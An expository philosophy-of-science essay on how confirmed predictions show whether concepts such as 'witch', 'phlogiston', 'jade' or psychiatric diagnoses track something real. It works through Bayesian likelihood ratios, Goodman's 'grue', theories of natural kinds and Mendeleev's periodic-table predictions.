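# Predictive success as a test of whether a concept tracks something real, and why unfalsifiable explanations fail it

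## Concepts, predictions and evidence

A concept groups some things together and leaves the rest out. People once used "witch" and "phlogiston" to sort the world as confidently as chemists now use "element". Courts tried people as witches, and many eighteenth-century chemists, including able ones, explained combustion by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning materials gave off. Yet nobody had the powers that the courts feared, and phlogiston does not exist. What distinguishes concepts that name something real from those that only seem to?

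Predictive success looks like a better guide to whether a concept tracks something real than confidence or scientific standing. In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, Koslicki (2008) lists "witch", with "angel" and "Sagittarius", among classifications that may come from superstition or pseudo-science, and "phlogiston", with "aether", among those that belonged to respected science until scientists discarded them. If a concept names something, the people who use it should be able to correctly work out things they did not already know.

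This section covers how far a record of confirmed predictions can distinguish concepts that track something real from those that don't, where that test has misled people, and why an explanation that fits every observation gains no support from any of them. These issues also bear on claims that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, many of which nobody can test directly.

### Concepts and hypotheses

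Concepts such as phlogiston and copper are neither true nor false, so people test them through hypotheses that can be true or false, such as "burning materials release phlogiston" or "the next sample of copper will conduct electricity". These hypotheses usually predict that things of a certain kind will also have a property that isn't part of the kind's definition. If doctors define a disease as a fever with a rash, finding that every patient has a rash doesn't test the concept, because the definition guarantees it.

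Psychiatrists have had to spell this procedure out because they do not know the causes of most of the disorders they diagnose. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five phases for establishing a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory studies, delimitation from other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, points out that only description and delimitation are stages of a method. The other three are sources of evidence, and they supply the hypotheses that patients with the same diagnosis will share a laboratory finding, that their illness will run a similar course, and that their relatives will have it more often than other people do. The evidence has to come from features "not linked with their definition" (*Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept of Bipolar Disorder*, 2025).

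Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia. They concluded that patients who had the symptoms but a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. According to *The autism puzzle* (2013), American psychiatrists later separated schizophrenia from schizophreniform disorder on the basis of these findings. The evidence counted against the hypothesis that everyone with those symptoms had the same illness. It did not make the concept of schizophrenia itself true or false, but psychiatrists revised the concept to fit the evidence.

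In Robins and Guze's scheme, as Rodríguez Puente reads it, researchers who find no supporting evidence for a category describe it afresh rather than end the inquiry. This is sensible as long as researchers then test predictions made from the new description. But if they only ever adjust the category to fit results they already have, no result can count against it.

The evidence can also conflict. Kenneth Kendler, who expanded the scheme in 1980 to eight "validators" (types of study that bear on a diagnosis), later conceded that different validators can support different definitions of the same disorder. For example, one definition might better identify illnesses that run in families, while another might better predict recovery. Kendler accepted that psychiatrists then have to make a value judgment about which validators matter more.

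### Prediction, retrodiction and explanation

A prediction is a statement, drawn from a hypothesis, about what an observation will show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the term was narrower in the early literature, where a theory's consequence was a prediction only if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody already had. Philosophers have long disputed whether this difference in timing should affect how much a success counts.

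Retrodiction is inference to a past or already known fact. Long before Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Sometimes the fact is past but still unknown. Nineteenth-century linguists inferred that the ancestor of the Indo-European languages had a set of consonants that all its known descendants had lost. No known inscription contained these consonants, and few colleagues accepted the idea. In the twentieth century, scholars deciphered Hittite, an ancient Indo-European language, and found two of the missing consonants in it. So later evidence can contradict a hypothesis about the remote past, because the hypothesis has consequences for what people will dig up and read.

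An explanation is an account of why something happened, usually in terms of a cause or a law. Explanation and prediction can each occur without the other. Forecasters can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. A doctor whose patient recovers can credit the treatment, but could have said that the treatment came too late if the patient had got worse. Each explanation fits its outcome, but neither would have helped anyone predict whether the patient would recover.

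### What "tracks something real" means

A concept tracks something real when its members share a structure or cause, so that learning about some of them tells us about others. Every sample of copper tested conducts electricity, for example, and people rightly expect the next one to conduct it too. Koslicki contrasts copper with "objects that are currently in my visual field". Those objects all exist, but they share only their location, so examining five of them tells us nothing about the sixth.

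A concept can fail either because it refers to nothing, as with phlogiston, or because the things it refers to have nothing important in common. The concern in psychiatry is mostly about the second kind of failure. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012) reports the psychiatrist Allen Frances's view that mental illness is real and many people suffer from it, but that the current diagnostic categories do not correspond to real disease entities.

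A concept may be useful without tracking anything real. Kendell and Jablensky's *Distinguishing between the validity and utility of psychiatric diagnoses* (2003) drew this distinction for psychiatry, and Jablensky's *Psychiatric classifications* (2016) adds that many diagnoses are useful because they convey information about outcome and response to treatment. This complicates using prediction as the test, since information about outcome is a sort of prediction. "Patient in intensive care" predicts death rather well, though the patients it covers have no single disease in common. It therefore matters why a prediction comes true, and whether a shared cause best explains its success.

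Neither familiarity nor usefulness shows that a concept tracks something real. The third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, gave psychiatrists checklists of symptoms, and clinicians who used them agreed with one another more often. *Beyond DSM Categories* (2026) repeats the psychiatrist Steven Hyman's warning that once researchers adopt such checklists as their default units of study, they start to treat the boundaries as natural. Agreement among users shows that they have learned the same rules, and people could learn shared rules for identifying witches even though witches don't exist.

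Specialists disagree about whether a real grouping needs a sharp boundary. Jablensky would call a diagnosis valid only if researchers have shown it to be a discrete entity, and he thinks most diagnoses have not met that standard. A shared structure or cause would not be enough to meet it. Kendler (2016), in *The nature of psychiatric disorders*, distinguishes realism modelled on the chemical elements from realism modelled on biological species, and finds that the species model fits psychiatry much better. A zoologist can learn a great deal about a species from a few specimens even where it shades into its neighbours, so a blurred edge does not by itself show that a concept tracks nothing real. Koslicki allows that naturalness may be a matter of degree, with clear cases at both ends and much indeterminacy between them.

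### Bayes' theorem in odds form

How much should a successful prediction change anyone's mind? Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the British cleric Thomas Bayes, gives the usual answer. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. In this form the theorem reads:

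**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds before the new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The prior odds can rest on how common such things are, whether anyone knows of a mechanism, or how contrived the hypothesis looks. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence changes the odds only through this ratio.

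"Likelihood" here means the probability of the observation given the hypothesis, which can differ widely from the probability of the hypothesis given the observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American deaths in 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, but only about 8% of people aged 75 or older died.

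Much of the appeal of Bayes' theorem is that people who start from different prior odds can still agree on the likelihood ratio. The theorem also separates questions that are often confused. *Statistics, Foundations of*, an encyclopedia article, uses the example of a patient with a positive test to distinguish whether the result is evidence of disease, how strongly one should now believe the patient has the disease, and whether to treat it. The likelihood ratio answers the question about evidence. Belief also depends on the prior odds, and the decision to treat depends on both of these and on how harmful each possible error would be.

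Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, imagines one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43% that the patient is sick.

The same arithmetic applies when the doubt is about the diagnosis rather than the patient. Suppose doctors propose a new diagnosis for people who have joint pain, fatigue and a particular rash. They think these are probably common complaints that sometimes occur together by chance, and they put the odds that the diagnosis marks a real disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. They then predict that most of these patients will develop the same form of kidney damage within five years. Kidney damage is not one of the criteria for the diagnosis. The doctors give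 the prediction an 80% chance of coming true if the disease is real and a 20% chance if it is not.

The prediction comes true. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. The doctors should now think there is a 50% chance that they have found a disease.

Suppose instead that they had predicted only that some of the patients would feel worse at some point in the five years. The probability of this outcome is 0.95 if the disease is real and 0.90 if it is not, because over five years some people in almost any group will feel worse. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a successful prediction raises the probability that the disease is real from 20% to about 21%.

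| Prediction | Probability if the disease is real | Probability if it is not | Odds if the prediction succeeds | Odds if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients develop the same kidney damage | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Some patients feel worse at some point | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 1 to 3.8 | 1 to 8 |

A failure of the vague prediction would still count against the hypothesis, but the prediction would hardly ever fail, whether or not the disease were real, so its successes are weak evidence. Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, and the doctors would need 26 independent successes of the vague prediction to match one success of the sharp one. If success were exactly as probable without the disease as with it, the ratio would be 1 and no number of successes would support the hypothesis. An explanation that fits everything has this problem.

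The strength of a prediction as evidence depends on how many times more probable the observation is under the hypothesis than under its rival, even if it is improbable under both. An observation with a probability of 0.04 if the disease is real and 0.01 if it is not also has a ratio of 4, so it would raise the odds as much as the kidney damage did.

The figures for the diagnosis are less certain than those for Yudkowsky's test. A laboratory can count how many sick and healthy people test positive, but the doctors have to estimate their figures because nobody has a large set of proposed diagnoses already sorted into real and spurious. Rough limits can be enough. If the doctors are sure only that the likelihood ratio lies between 2 and 8, the posterior odds lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1.

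The choice of rival is a harder problem. "Not a real disease" covers many possibilities, and the doctors' figure of 0.2 applied to only one of them, chance overlap among common complaints. Another possibility is that doctors reserve the new label for their sickest patients, whose kidneys fail for many reasons. The kidney damage might then have a probability of 0.6 even if the disease is not real. The ratio would fall to about 1.3, and the same success would raise the probability that the disease is real from 20% to only 25%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic describes the general difficulty that a hypothesis can beat every competitor anyone has formulated and still do worse than one nobody has yet considered.

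## Real kinds as groupings that support reliable inference

Pure gold has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so anyone who has measured one sample knows the density of the next. But people use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite (density about 3.3) and nephrite (about 3.0), so a jeweller who has measured one piece cannot tell which density the next will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives jade as an example of a grouping that many people would suppose is a natural kind but isn't.

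Gold is projectible with respect to density because the density found in measured samples extends to unmeasured ones. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, defines projectibility for pairs of predicates (words or phrases that are true of some things and false of others). P is projectible relative to Q if one can legitimately infer that something is Q from its being P. For example, one can infer "melts at 1560 K" from "is beryllium", but only trivia such as "has a mass of less than 2 kg" from "has a mass of 1 kg".

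A concept can support some inferences and not others. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, quotes the philosopher P. D. Magnus's observation that both minerals called jade are fairly hard, which makes any piece of jade inedible and suitable for stone tools. A toolmaker could have used the concept successfully for a lifetime without learning that it covered two minerals. A concept's success at one kind of prediction may show little about how well it will do at another.

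### Grue and entrenchment

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what makes an inference from observed cases legitimate. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, such as 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

Suppose gemmologists have examined 10,000 emeralds, all before 2100, and found every one green. Every one is then also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. The first hypothesis implies that an emerald miners first dig up in 2101 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue and will have been blue all along, since nothing in the definition of grue requires a stone to change colour.

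The "green" and "grue" hypotheses both give each of the 10,000 observations a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them do not change. Nearly everyone is sure that the emerald of 2101 will be green, but their preference for "green" over "grue" has to come from the prior odds.

Goodman argued that "grue" needs a date in its definition only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". He was answering the objection that the date makes "grue" artificial. He added "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before the date and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which they would explain as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

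Goodman's own solution was to favor entrenched predicates. A predicate becomes entrenched as people use it in predictions, and "green" has a long record of successful use that "grue" lacks. When two hypotheses fit the same evidence but conflict about new cases, Goodman chooses the one whose predicate is better entrenched. This rule still allows new scientific terms, because they can inherit entrenchment from related older ones and often have no entrenched rival.

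Critics object that entrenchment is a fact about our habits, not emeralds. If people had always spoken of "grue", their predictions about the colour of emeralds would have been just as successful so far. "Witch" was also entrenched after centuries of use. Goodman accepted that the difference between good and bad predictions depends on how people have used language. His rule probably describes which predictions people make, but it gives no independent reason to expect a green emerald in 2101.

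Khalidi suspects that the puzzle of "grue" and "bleen" has no satisfactory answer. Someone could adjust all the other properties to match them, until these odd properties clustered as neatly as the familiar ones. He thinks philosophers can make more progress on explaining why the familiar ones cluster.

### Similarity, mechanisms and causes

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed that projectible predicates are those that apply to things of a kind, and that members of a kind are similar to one another. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one that are both grue. People are born with a rough sense of similarity, and Quine thought natural selection had fitted it to real divisions in nature. Sankey, in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, quotes his remark that creatures who keep drawing the wrong conclusions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy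 tendency to die" before they reproduce.

Natural selection cannot explain why "green" is better than "grue". Before 2100, an animal that expected things to be grue would survive just as well as one that expected them to be green. Quine also held that science has to correct our inborn sense of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Khalidi objects that everything resembles everything else in some respect. Beryllium and bromine, for example, both have English names that begin with "b". A theory of kinds therefore has to explain which respects matter.

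Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, draws on John Locke to help explain why some groupings support reliable inference. If every sample of a substance so far has behaved a certain way because of its inner structure, that is evidence about the next sample only if there is reason to think its structure is similar. This condition holds for the density of gold but not for that of jade.

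Boyd's own theory covers kinds whose members share no single structure. In what he calls a homeostatic property cluster, certain properties often occur together and some mechanism tends to keep them together. Species are his main example. The members of a species share many features of anatomy and behaviour, though no member need have them all, and interbreeding helps to keep the features together. New species develop from old ones through intermediate populations, and Boyd thinks that a definition with a sharp boundary would hide this.

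On this view, people can define "fish fork" more or less as they like, but biologists have to fit their definition of "gene" to what they discover, because they use the concept to predict and explain.

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a grouping to support reliable inference. The thermostat in his guest room is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but if its wiring were faulty, his guests could not count on a steady temperature. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* do not interbreed, yet they are so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical. Slater suggests that such likeness can persist without a mechanism to preserve it, because nothing has disturbed what both species inherited.

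Slater proposes to define kinds by stable clusters of properties and to leave open what makes them stable. He compares such a cluster to a clique of five friends, Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can expect Sarah and Tim to be there too. A cluster is stable if, for many of the smaller groups of properties within it, a thing that has all the properties in the group probably has most of the others in the cluster. This connection must also be one that would still have held if circumstances had been somewhat different. Slater lets each science decide how much stability it needs. For example, a species that natural selection is slowly pulling apart may be stable enough for medicine.

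Slater uses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke to show why robustness matters. Suppose a ball lands on red fifty times in a row on a roulette wheel that everyone knows is fair, and by luck will land on red for the next fifty spins too. "All hundred spins land on red" is then true and fits every observation so far, but nobody is entitled to predict red on the fifty-first spin, because the run could easily have gone otherwise. A biased wheel could have produced the same fifty results, and then the prediction would have been reasonable. The cases differ in what people know about the wheel, which the list of results does not contain.

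Khalidi thinks stability needs a cause but not always a mechanism. On his account, a kind is a set of properties of which some regularly cause others. Beryllium's atomic number, 4, is largely responsible for its melting point and rigidity, although no mechanism inside the atom keeps these properties in balance. Different mechanisms can also produce the same kind. Chromosomes mainly determine sex in humans, and temperature often does in reptiles, but Khalidi counts male and female as the same kinds in both.

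Electrons are a difficult case for Khalidi. All electrons have the same mass, charge and spin, and physicists know of no cause that makes these three properties occur together. Khalidi replies that the three properties cause everything else electrons do, and that causal explanation may have to stop somewhere. This is a fair reply, but in making it he concedes that a perfectly stable cluster can exist without a known cause, as Slater's account allows.

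Stable associations support prediction under the usual conditions, but knowledge of causes still helps people work out when an association will break down. If a technician pumped the air out of a sealed chamber with a barometer inside, the barometer would fall. Someone who knew only that barometers fall before storms would then expect a storm, while someone who knew why barometers fall would not.

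### Is projectibility enough?

The philosopher Sören Häggqvist proposed in 2005 that projectibility is all there is to being a natural kind. Some clusters of properties, he thought, may be brute facts. Valero develops this into a theory in which a kind is more natural the more generalisations it supports and the fewer exceptions they have. On this theory "tiger" is highly natural, since it supports conclusions about anatomy, behaviour and ancestry, while "discovered on a Tuesday" is barely natural and jade is somewhere in between.

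Valero's scale captures differences that a yes-or-no test misses. English speakers once used "fish" for aquatic animals, including whales and starfish, but now use it for cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Khalidi counts only the newer grouping as a kind. Valero replies that the older one also supported inferences, such as that an animal needs water to survive and has adapted to moving through it. The newer grouping supports more inferences, so the change was an improvement, but the old concept was still much better than "wet creature".

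Tennessine, element 117, looks like a counterexample. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer pointed out that scientists had made only six atoms of it, none of which lasted a second, so chemists could hardly generalise from samples. Valero answers that this limits what people can learn about tennessine, not what is true of it. Theoretical models already predict a melting point of 350 to 550 °C. He treats projectibility as a fact about which properties go together, whether or not anyone has drawn the inference.

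Even if being a natural kind consists in projectibility, a record of predictive success is only evidence of projectibility. So far "grue" fits every emerald that "green" fits, but if emeralds are green, "grue" will fail in 2101.

The variety of a concept's successful predictions helps us decide what explains them. "Patient in intensive care" predicts little apart from death, which the severity of the patients' conditions is enough to explain. When a concept predicts many seemingly unrelated properties, a shared structure or cause becomes more probable, because a rival explanation has to account for each success separately. It is still not certain, since the concept of caloric, a heat fluid that many chemists once believed in, supported a range of good predictions even though caloric does not exist.

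### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) contains another test that does not refer to causes. Dennett, an American philosopher, used the idea of data compression to examine in what sense beliefs are real. He proposed that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list them, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description can be useful even if it gets some of the data wrong.

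Suppose a collector has 1,000 stones and records ten yes-or-no properties of each, such as whether it scratches glass. A full list takes 10,000 bits, one for each answer. If the stones belong to two minerals, and every stone of a given mineral has the same ten answers, the collector can write out the two sets of answers in 20 bits and then use one bit per stone to record its mineral. The whole description then takes 1,020 bits.

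Real stones are often impure, so suppose that 100 of the 10,000 answers do not match. The collector can correct them by noting where they are. Picking out one answer from 10,000 takes about 14 bits, so the corrections add about 1,400 bits. The description is still less than a quarter as long as the list.

The collector might instead sort the stones by whether they were found on a Tuesday. If the day is unrelated to the properties, and about half the stones have each property, around 5,000 answers will need correcting.

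| Way of describing the stones | Corrections | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| List every answer | none | 10,000 |
| Two minerals, all stones pure | none | 1,020 |
| Two minerals, some stones impure | 100 | 2,420 |
| Tuesday stones and other stones | about 5,000 | about 71,000 |

The example also shows why a real pattern can have exceptions. The division into two minerals would still save space as long as there were fewer than about 640 corrections, and a more compact way of recording them would raise that limit. Dennett accepted that two people may tolerate different amounts of error to get a simpler description, and so find different patterns in the same data. He thought that both patterns could be real.

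Compression does not solve Goodman's puzzle, however. "All green" and "all grue" shorten the record of 10,000 emeralds equally, apart from the length of any definitions needed, which depends on the language. The fifty reds on the fair roulette wheel also have a very short description, but they don't help predict the next spin. A collector can test whether the two minerals are more than a tidy summary by classifying new stones by a few of their properties and checking whether the other properties are as expected.

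### Do real kinds explain why induction works?

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), Hilary Kornblith argued that the success of induction in science is evidence for real kinds. He argued that if mature sciences merely grouped things by conspicuous features that suit human interests, it would be a miracle that predictions made with their categories so often came true. He concluded that something in nature must bind each kind's properties together.

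Sankey (1997), in *Induction and Natural Kinds*, points out that Kornblith assumes that induction is reliable and asks what explains this. Kornblith's argument does not address people who doubt induction altogether, but Sankey wanted to answer them too. He argued that we are justified in using induction because the world contains natural kinds whose members all share certain essential properties, so unobserved members have those properties just as observed members do.

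The philosopher of science Stathis Psillos thought this argument was circular. Sankey believes in natural kinds because they best explain the success of science. But inference to the best explanation, like induction, goes beyond what its premises guarantee, so anyone who distrusts all such inferences will distrust this one too. Sankey had replied to a similar objection in 1997 that the two forms of inference are different, so he was not using induction from observed cases to justify itself, but that reply does not answer a sceptic who doubts both.

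Sankey later replied that induction is justified because natural kinds make it reliable. They would do so even if nobody had argued for them, so the justification does not depend on the argument for natural kinds. This reply depends on reliabilism, the theory that a way of forming beliefs is justified if it is reliable, whether or not the person using it can show that it is. An opponent can insist that people also need good reason to think their method reliable. Sankey responds that this objection assumes a rival theory of justification, which would need its own argument.

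Sankey's reply is consistent, but it would not help anyone find out whether induction is reliable. People are justified in using induction if there are natural kinds, but may not be otherwise, and his only way to tell whether there are natural kinds is another inference of the disputed sort. It is also unclear whether natural kinds solve the problem of "grue". Sankey reports Bruce Langtry's point that "grue" is defined from "green" and "blue", which may themselves name natural kinds.

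The circularity matters less to someone who accepts ordinary scientific reasoning and wants to know about one concept. They can ask what the likelihood ratio of its successes is, as the doctors did for their proposed diagnosis. The ratio varies between concepts because some inductions succeed without a corresponding kind. Sankey's examples include trams and a particular potted plant that has always thrived after watering. Someone who steps in front of a moving car can predict the result very well, but as Sankey noted in 1997, a charging buffalo or a falling boulder would be just as dangerous. The prediction works because a heavy object is moving fast, whether or not "car" is a natural kind.

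### Many classifications, or no natural kinds at all

John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, accepts that classifications can reflect real similarities but denies that any single classification is the right one. He calls this view promiscuous realism. Gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, though neither belongs to the botanical genus *Lilium*, and Dupré regards the gardeners' and the botanists' groupings as legitimate for their respective purposes. Biologists also divide organisms into species in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

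If Dupré is right, evidence that one concept tracks something real is not evidence against another concept that divides the same things differently. It would also be a mistake to ask which of two classifications is correct without saying what they are supposed to predict. But his view does not make all groupings equal. We can still find out whether the gardener's lilies have anything in common that matters to a gardener, and they might not.

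The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking agreed that some classifications are more natural than others but argued in 2007 that there is no such thing as a natural kind, meaning no single well-defined class that contains electrons, tigers and gold and leaves out the rest. He based this mainly on the number of incompatible theories that philosophers had produced. The disagreements among Boyd, Slater, Khalidi and Valero tend to support him. They all count gold as a kind, but they disagree about what makes it one and about how to classify jade or the older concept of fish. However, Hacking's argument doesn't affect questions such as whether the next piece of jade will have the same density as the last, which can be answered without a general theory of natural kinds.

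Hacking's earlier work raises a more practical problem, which is that people who learn how experts have classified them may change how they see themselves and behave. Hacking therefore thought it misleading to treat social groupings as divisions made by nature. Boyd replied that beliefs and classifications affect the world through ordinary causes, and that a grouping is no less real when people's ideas helped create it.

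Even if Boyd is right, such effects complicate the evidence. A widespread belief that a bank run is coming can cause one, so the prediction comes true even though the bank was sound. Similarly, people given a psychological label may start to behave as they and others expect from the label. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the prediction also holds among people who fit the description but have never heard of the label.

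## Which confirmed predictions count, and for how much

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in order of atomic weight, the weight of an element's atoms on a scale where hydrogen is about 1. Similar elements recurred at intervals, so he placed them in groups and left gaps where no known element fitted. In 1871 he described three of the missing elements in detail, which he expected to resemble the lighter elements aluminium, boron and silicon. By 1886 chemists had found all three, now called gallium, scandium and germanium.

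If Mendeleev's groups tracked something real, he should have been able to predict the properties of undiscovered elements from those of known ones. The table compares his predictions for two then-undiscovered elements with modern measurements.

| Property | Eka-aluminium (predicted) | Gallium (measured) | Eka-silicon (predicted) | Germanium (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 | 72 | 72.6 |
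| Density (g/cm³) | 6.0 | 5.91 | 5.5 | 5.32 |
| Formula of oxide | Ea₂O₃ | Ga₂O₃ | EsO₂ | GeO₂ |
| Density of oxide (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.88 | 4.7 | 4.23 |

The density of germanium's oxide once looked like an even better match. In his 1889 lecture *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev reported that germanium's discoverer had measured this density as 4.703.

Mendeleev's usual method was to average the figures for an element's four neighbours in the table. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, describe how he checked it on selenium, whose atomic weight chemists already knew. Its neighbours sulphur, arsenic, bromine and tellurium have weights of 32, 75, 80 and 127.5, which average about 78.6, and selenium's is 79. For gallium the same method gives 70.9, but he published a lower figure and did not explain why.

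### The whole record

Mendeleev predicted many more elements than the famous three. Chemists later found five of the others, including technetium and polonium. Five more matched no real element. He had expected them at atomic weights between 140 and 175, where most of the elements are lanthanides, very similar metals that did not fit his columns. In 1904 he added two elements lighter than hydrogen. One was "coronium", which was supposed to explain a green line in the light of the sun's corona (the line comes from iron). He thought the other made up the ether, the medium that many physicists had believed carried light.

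He also made mistakes about elements that do exist. According to Scerri and Worrall, he expected gallium's melting point to fall between those of aluminium and indium, which are both well above 100 °C, but gallium melts at about 30 °C.

Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, discusses Eric Scerri's 2007 tally of those predictions. Scerri put the success rate at half and thought it unimpressive, though his list has eight successes and seven failures. Stewart thinks Mendeleev deserves more credit. He counts the five failures among the lanthanides as one mistake and excludes coronium and the ether because Mendeleev did not derive them from the properties of any known element. However, a stricter scorer could also count as failures six blanks that Mendeleev left among the lightest elements in 1904, which no one has filled.

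| Way of counting | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scerri's list | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| Scerri's list and the six blanks of 1904 | 8 | 13 | 38% |
| Stewart's weighting | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Even the eight successes are open to dispute. Mendeleev expected protactinium to be a heavier relative of tantalum, but chemists now put it in a different family.

A success rate means little until we know what rate to expect by chance. Being right half the time is unimpressive for coin tosses but remarkable for lottery numbers. Mendeleev's task was much more like picking lottery numbers, since he had to predict an unknown element's atomic weight and which known elements it would resemble.

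### How much one success is worth

Mendeleev's predicted density for gallium was 0.09 g/cm³ too high. Suppose his groups meant nothing and he was guessing, with every density in a range 10 g/cm³ wide equally probable. His chance of coming within 0.15 g/cm³ of the true value, above or below, would be 0.3 / 10, or 3%. If the groups are real, a rough average of neighbouring elements' densities might come that close 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.03 = 20. A chemist who had put the odds that the groups were real at 1 to 4 should have raised them to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

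The 3% depends on the width of the range and on the assumption that guesses are spread evenly across it. The 60% is an estimate. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the margin of 0.15 to suit the result or picked gallium's density because the prediction succeeded.

How much a successful prediction counts depends most on the rival explanation it is compared with. A chemist who doubted that there was any general law might still have noticed that aluminium and indium are alike, and guessed that a metal between them would have a density between theirs, 2.7 and 7.3. The window of 0.3 is about 6.5% of this narrower range, so the ratio falls to about 9, and the same success raises the probability from 20% to only about 70%.

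The measurement also has to be independent of the prediction. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran did not know of Mendeleev's prediction when he discovered gallium. But according to Slate's *Blogging the Periodic Table*, his first figures for its weight and density disagreed with Mendeleev's, Mendeleev insisted they were wrong, and Lecoq de Boisbaudran then published new figures that agreed. Scientists who recheck only the results that disagree with a theory will tend to favour it, even if they report every measurement honestly. In this case the correction was right, since the modern density is close to Mendeleev's.

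### Three senses of "novel"

Many philosophers think a prediction has to be novel to count for much, but they use "novel" in three senses. A predicted fact may be novel because nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. It may be novel because the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if everyone knew it. Or it may be novel because it would be unexpected if a rival theory were true. Elie Zahar and John Worrall developed the second sense in the 1970s.

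| Fact, and the theory it supports | New in time? | New in use? | Unexpected on the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, for Mendeleev's groups | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he was guessing |
| The shift in Mercury's orbit, for general relativity | No | Yes | Yes, on Newton's theory |
| The backward motion of planets, for Copernicus's theory | No | Yes | No, on Ptolemy's fitted theory |
| Tomorrow's sunrise, for a new theory of gravity | Yes | Yes | No |

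A fact that was unknown when a theory was built is new in time. It is also new in use, because nobody could have used it to build the theory. Rival theories may still predict a fact that is new in either sense, as they all predict tomorrow's sunrise.

The motion of the planets shows why it matters whether an observation was used to build the theory it is said to support. Seen from the Earth, a planet sometimes seems to stop and move backwards for a while. Copernicus's theory implies this, because the Earth and the other planets go round the sun at different speeds and overtake one another. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had planets move on circles whose centres moved on larger circles, and he had to take the speeds from the observed motions. Scerri and Worrall conclude that the backward motion strongly supports Copernicus's theory and gives Ptolemy's little or no support.

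Ptolemy's theory, with its speeds fitted to observation, makes the planets' backward motion certain, so a likelihood ratio comparing it with Copernicus's theory would favor neither. But Ptolemy's general idea allowed many other speeds, most of which would have produced different motions, so it gave the observed motions a much lower probability than the fitted version did.

### Prediction against accommodation

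Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) used the name "predictivist thesis" for the view that evidence discovered after a theory was proposed supports the theory more strongly than evidence already known. Maher counted Leibniz, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among its supporters, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among its opponents. Mill thought successful predictions impressed only the "ignorant vulgar".

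Opponents argue that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters, meaning what the theory implies or how probable it makes the evidence. Bayes' theorem has no term for the date the evidence was found. Scerri and Worrall point out that Lecoq de Boisbaudran could just as easily have found gallium in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table. They think it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would then have supported Mendeleev's ideas significantly less.

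Maher's best-known argument for the predictivist thesis is about coin tosses. Suppose someone predicts the results of 100 tosses before the first one, and the first 99 turn out as predicted. Most people would trust the prediction for the last toss. Now suppose someone else watches the 99 tosses, writes down the results and adds a prediction for the last one. Nobody would give this prediction more than an even chance. Yet both lists fit the same 99 results, and they may also make the same prediction for the last toss.

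The probability of predicting 99 coin tosses correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if the odds were a million to one against the predictor having a reliable method, this success would make it almost certain that they had one. Someone who copies down the results after the tosses will match them whatever they are, so the match is no evidence of a method.

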